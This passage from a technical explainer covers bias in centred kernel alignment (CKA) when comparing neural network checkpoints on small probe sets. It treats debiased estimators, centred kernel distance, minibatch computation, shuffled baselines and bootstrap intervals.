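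| Inputs | γ = 16 | γ = 50 | γ = 768 | γ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The bias also affects layers that do resemble each other. If ρ is the CKA that an unlimited probe set would give, the same calculation for normally distributed states yields

1 − CKA ≈ (1 − ρ) × n / (n + γ)

A small probe set therefore makes every change look smaller, especially in layers that use many directions. With 100 inputs and a ρ of 0.80, the score is 0.82 if γ is 10 and 0.93 if γ is 200. Part of the drop that Neerudu and colleagues found in later layers could come from a fall in γ. Some of it is probably real, because they also trained classifiers on each layer's states, and accuracy differed more between the two checkpoints where CKA was lower. Their comparison between models is less secure. They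 read GPT-2's generally higher CKA as a sign that its pre-trained states are more widely useful, but GPT-2 and BERT may have different chance levels.

### Dropping each input's comparison with itself

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Setting it to zero is not quite enough, because centring subtracts an average to which every input has contributed. In 2012 Song and colleagues published an estimator that handles both problems. Take the Gram matrices K and L before centring, set their diagonals to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows. Then

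H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L))

The second and third terms do the centring, using only combinations of different inputs. The formula needs at least four inputs, so the three-input example has no debiased score. Identical layers still score 1, while unrelated layers score about 0 with a typical deviation of √2/n, or 0.014 for 100 inputs, so small negative scores are normal.

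Standard and debiased CKA give different results for four inputs whose hidden states are all equally far apart. Standard CKA is 1 no matter how the second checkpoint shuffles those states among the inputs. Debiased CKA is 0/0, which is the right answer because no pair of inputs is closer than any other, so the layer has no pattern to compare.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the bias on random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with tables that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns (from 0.07 to 0.71, by the formula they quote), while debiased CKA stayed at 0.

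They then compared two image networks with recordings of human brains responding to the same pictures. As controls, they shuffled the brain data to pair each picture with the response to a different one, or replaced the data with random numbers. For magnetic recordings from the back of the head, standard CKA was the same with the correct and shuffled orders. For brain scans of the visual cortex, it was only slightly higher with the correct order. Debiased CKA was 0 for both controls and positive only for the scans in the correct order. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

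Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds to a general structure typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is available. Averaged over all possible shuffles, standard linear CKA is exactly

√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1)

where P_X and P_Y are the participation ratios of the two state matrices on the probe set itself. The shuffled score therefore depends only on how many directions each system uses. Random numbers use more directions than brain responses do, which would explain why they scored higher.

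This debiasing corrects only for the limited number of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA still comes out too low when the experimenter records only some of the neurons. If two identical layers each use 100 directions and the experimenter reads a separate random set of 100 coordinates from each, the score is about 0.50 instead of 1. This bias affects brain recordings, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the cells, but not language models whose states the experimenter can read in full.

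### Centred kernel distance

Debiased CKA is still slightly biased, since a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased in general. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied a measure without this problem. Where CKA takes the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, the centred kernel distance (CKD) takes the distance between them. For two layers of width d and a large probe set,

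CKD² ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (Kᵢⱼ/d − Lᵢⱼ/d)²

Multiplying out the square gives three sums: K with itself, L with itself, and K with L. Each has an unbiased estimator, and sums and differences of unbiased estimates are also unbiased.

No such estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. Xiong and colleagues proved this by imagining a random choice of neurons, but the argument carries over to a random choice of inputs. Take a layer of width 1 in which half the states are 1 and half are −1. Further training doubles the states of a share q of the inputs, regardless of sign, and leaves the others alone. Over all inputs,

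CKA = (1 + q)² / (1 + 3q)

The average result of any formula applied to n inputs is a polynomial in q, because the probability of drawing any particular sample is a polynomial in q. The expression above is not a polynomial, so no formula's average can equal it for every q. The same is true if training instead reverses the sign of the hidden state for a share q of inputs, because the mean squared Procrustes distance is then 2 − 2|1 − 2q|, which has a corner at q = 1/2. The mean squared direct distance is q in the first case and 4q in the second, and counting the altered inputs in the sample gives an unbiased estimate of it.

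The same work bounds the error of the CKD² estimate. With n inputs and with N_X and N_Y neurons recorded from the two systems, let ε = 1/n + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Then

variance < C (CKD² ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The rate does not depend on how complicated the inputs are, so photographs need not require more samples than simple patterns. For brain recordings, the bound implies that recording more neurons eventually stops helping unless the number of inputs grows too, and the reverse.

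When every coordinate of a model is readable, there is no larger population of neurons to estimate. Song and colleagues' estimator then makes all three sums unbiased, and only the 1/n part of ε should remain. Quadrupling the inputs halves the typical error when the checkpoints clearly differ, and cuts it to about a quarter when they are almost the same. The bound can't be used to choose the number of inputs, because the constant in the proof is very loose (65,536 or more in some cases). Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the error from the data. They do not present CKD as a better measure than CKA. Unlike CKA, CKD changes when all the states are multiplied by the same factor, which may or may not be desirable.

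### Direct distance from a few inputs

A direct distance can be computed for a single sentence, without any other inputs. The mean squared distance over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the mean over all inputs of that kind. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual squared distances divided by √n, where n is the number of independent inputs. If that standard deviation is half the mean, 25 inputs give a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, whatever the width of the layer.

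Quantities that involve an average state are less simple. In the earlier notation for splitting the squared distance, the squared length of the measured mean shift is too large by the average ‖rᵢ‖² divided by n. With five prompts, as in *Delta Activations*, this adds a fifth of the average squared prompt-specific movement. As with CKA, averaging the dot product dᵢ · dⱼ over every pair of different inputs, instead of squaring the average movement, corrects the error.

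### Large probe sets in small batches

A large probe set may not fit in memory. For the wide image networks described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues solved this with minibatch CKA. They split the test images into batches of 256, computed Song and colleagues' three sums for each batch, and averaged each sum over the batches before forming the ratio. The expected value of each sum doesn't depend on the batch size, and the ratio converges to the score for the whole dataset.

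The order of these steps matters because averaging standard CKA over batches of 256 inputs would leave the bias of a single batch in place, however many batches there were. For random states of width 1,024, the average would stay near 0.80.

Minibatches discard information because they never compare inputs in different batches. With 10,000 inputs, one pass in batches of 256 covers less than 3 per cent of the pairs. Nguyen and colleagues made ten passes with different groupings. For linear CKA on a language model, an experimenter can often avoid the problem by using the second form of the formula, because the computer can build up the matrices X'Y, X'X and Y'Y as it reads the inputs.

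### The choice of inputs

More inputs of one kind make the score more precise for that kind, but they do not show what the score would be for another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. Pairs with very high or very low average CKA scored about the same on every dataset, while pairs in the middle of the range varied most. Two other relational measures showed a similar pattern. A CKA of 0.6 on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the same pair's CKA on another. However, 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a dataset as large as ImageNet, which has over a million.

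That work compared separately trained models. Two checkpoints of one model usually score near the top of the range, where the variation was small, but the drop on tool requests in *The Reasoning Trap* shows that their scores can also depend on the probe set. Neerudu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on two of their tasks changed BERT and GPT-2 least. If they measured each task on its own sentences, as their description suggests, their ranking of tasks mixes the effects of the training and the sentences. Running every fine-tuned version on one common probe set would separate these effects.

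Using every token as a row makes a probe set look larger than it is. A thousand tokens from ten texts are not a thousand independent inputs, because tokens in one text share its subject and context. For direct distance, the average remains unbiased, but the usual standard error is too small. If the squared distances of two tokens in one text have a correlation of 0.2, the thousand tokens are worth about

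1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 48

independent ones.

For CKA, the score itself is affected, even after debiasing. Both checkpoints tend to place tokens from the same text near each other, which raises CKA even if the checkpoints arrange the texts in unrelated ways. Suppose a probe set has 100 long texts, the part shared by tokens in the same text accounts for half the variance, and γ is 50. Debiased CKA is then about 0.11 when it should be 0, and adding tokens from the same texts does not lower it. To avoid this, the experimenter can use one row per text or leave out all comparisons between tokens from the same text.

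### Reference levels and intervals

Shuffling the rows of one state matrix gives the CKA score for unrelated checkpoints. In the three-input example, this score averages 0.80, which is higher than the 0.60 for the tripled coordinate, even though the two sets of states in that comparison are closely related.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a general correction. They shuffle 200 times, take the score τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, and rescale the observed score s:

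calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

This calibration works for any measure with a maximum of 1, and for CKA it closely matches the debiased formula. It was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models run on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, which seemed to show that better models converge on similar states. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45 for CKA, but it stayed near 0.87 for CKNNA. Measures based on neighbours, such as CKNNA, have a much lower chance level. Two unrelated models share about k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

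Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the score further, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers of one model at once and repeat the search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure. Comparing each layer only with its counterpart in the other checkpoint avoids the search. If the rows are tokens, each text's tokens must stay together in the shuffle.

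Two checkpoints of one model almost always score above a shuffled baseline, so judging whether a particular kind of training changed the model unusually requires comparisons between more closely related models. One is the comparison described earlier, between two runs that differ only in their random seed. Another is between two checkpoints saved a short time apart, which shows how far ordinary training steps move the model. A CKA of 0.95 means little if neighbouring checkpoints also score 0.95, but it is a clear change if they score 0.999. All these scores should come from the same probe set and the same estimator. Direct distance needs the same two reference comparisons.

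The bootstrap is the usual method for putting an interval around a score. The experimenter draws n inputs from the probe set with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much it varies. Only the inputs need resampling when every coordinate can be read. If the rows are tokens, this means resampling whole texts rather than individual tokens. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when CKD is close to 0, as it may be for neighbouring checkpoints.

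Bootstrapping debiased CKA brings back the bias that the estimator removed, because a bootstrap sample contains some inputs more than once and so compares them with their own copies. On average, the similarity matrix has about as many of these off-diagonal entries as diagonal ones, so the bias returns almost in full. Leaving out comparisons between copies prevents this, as does drawing smaller samples without replacement and adjusting the interval for their size.
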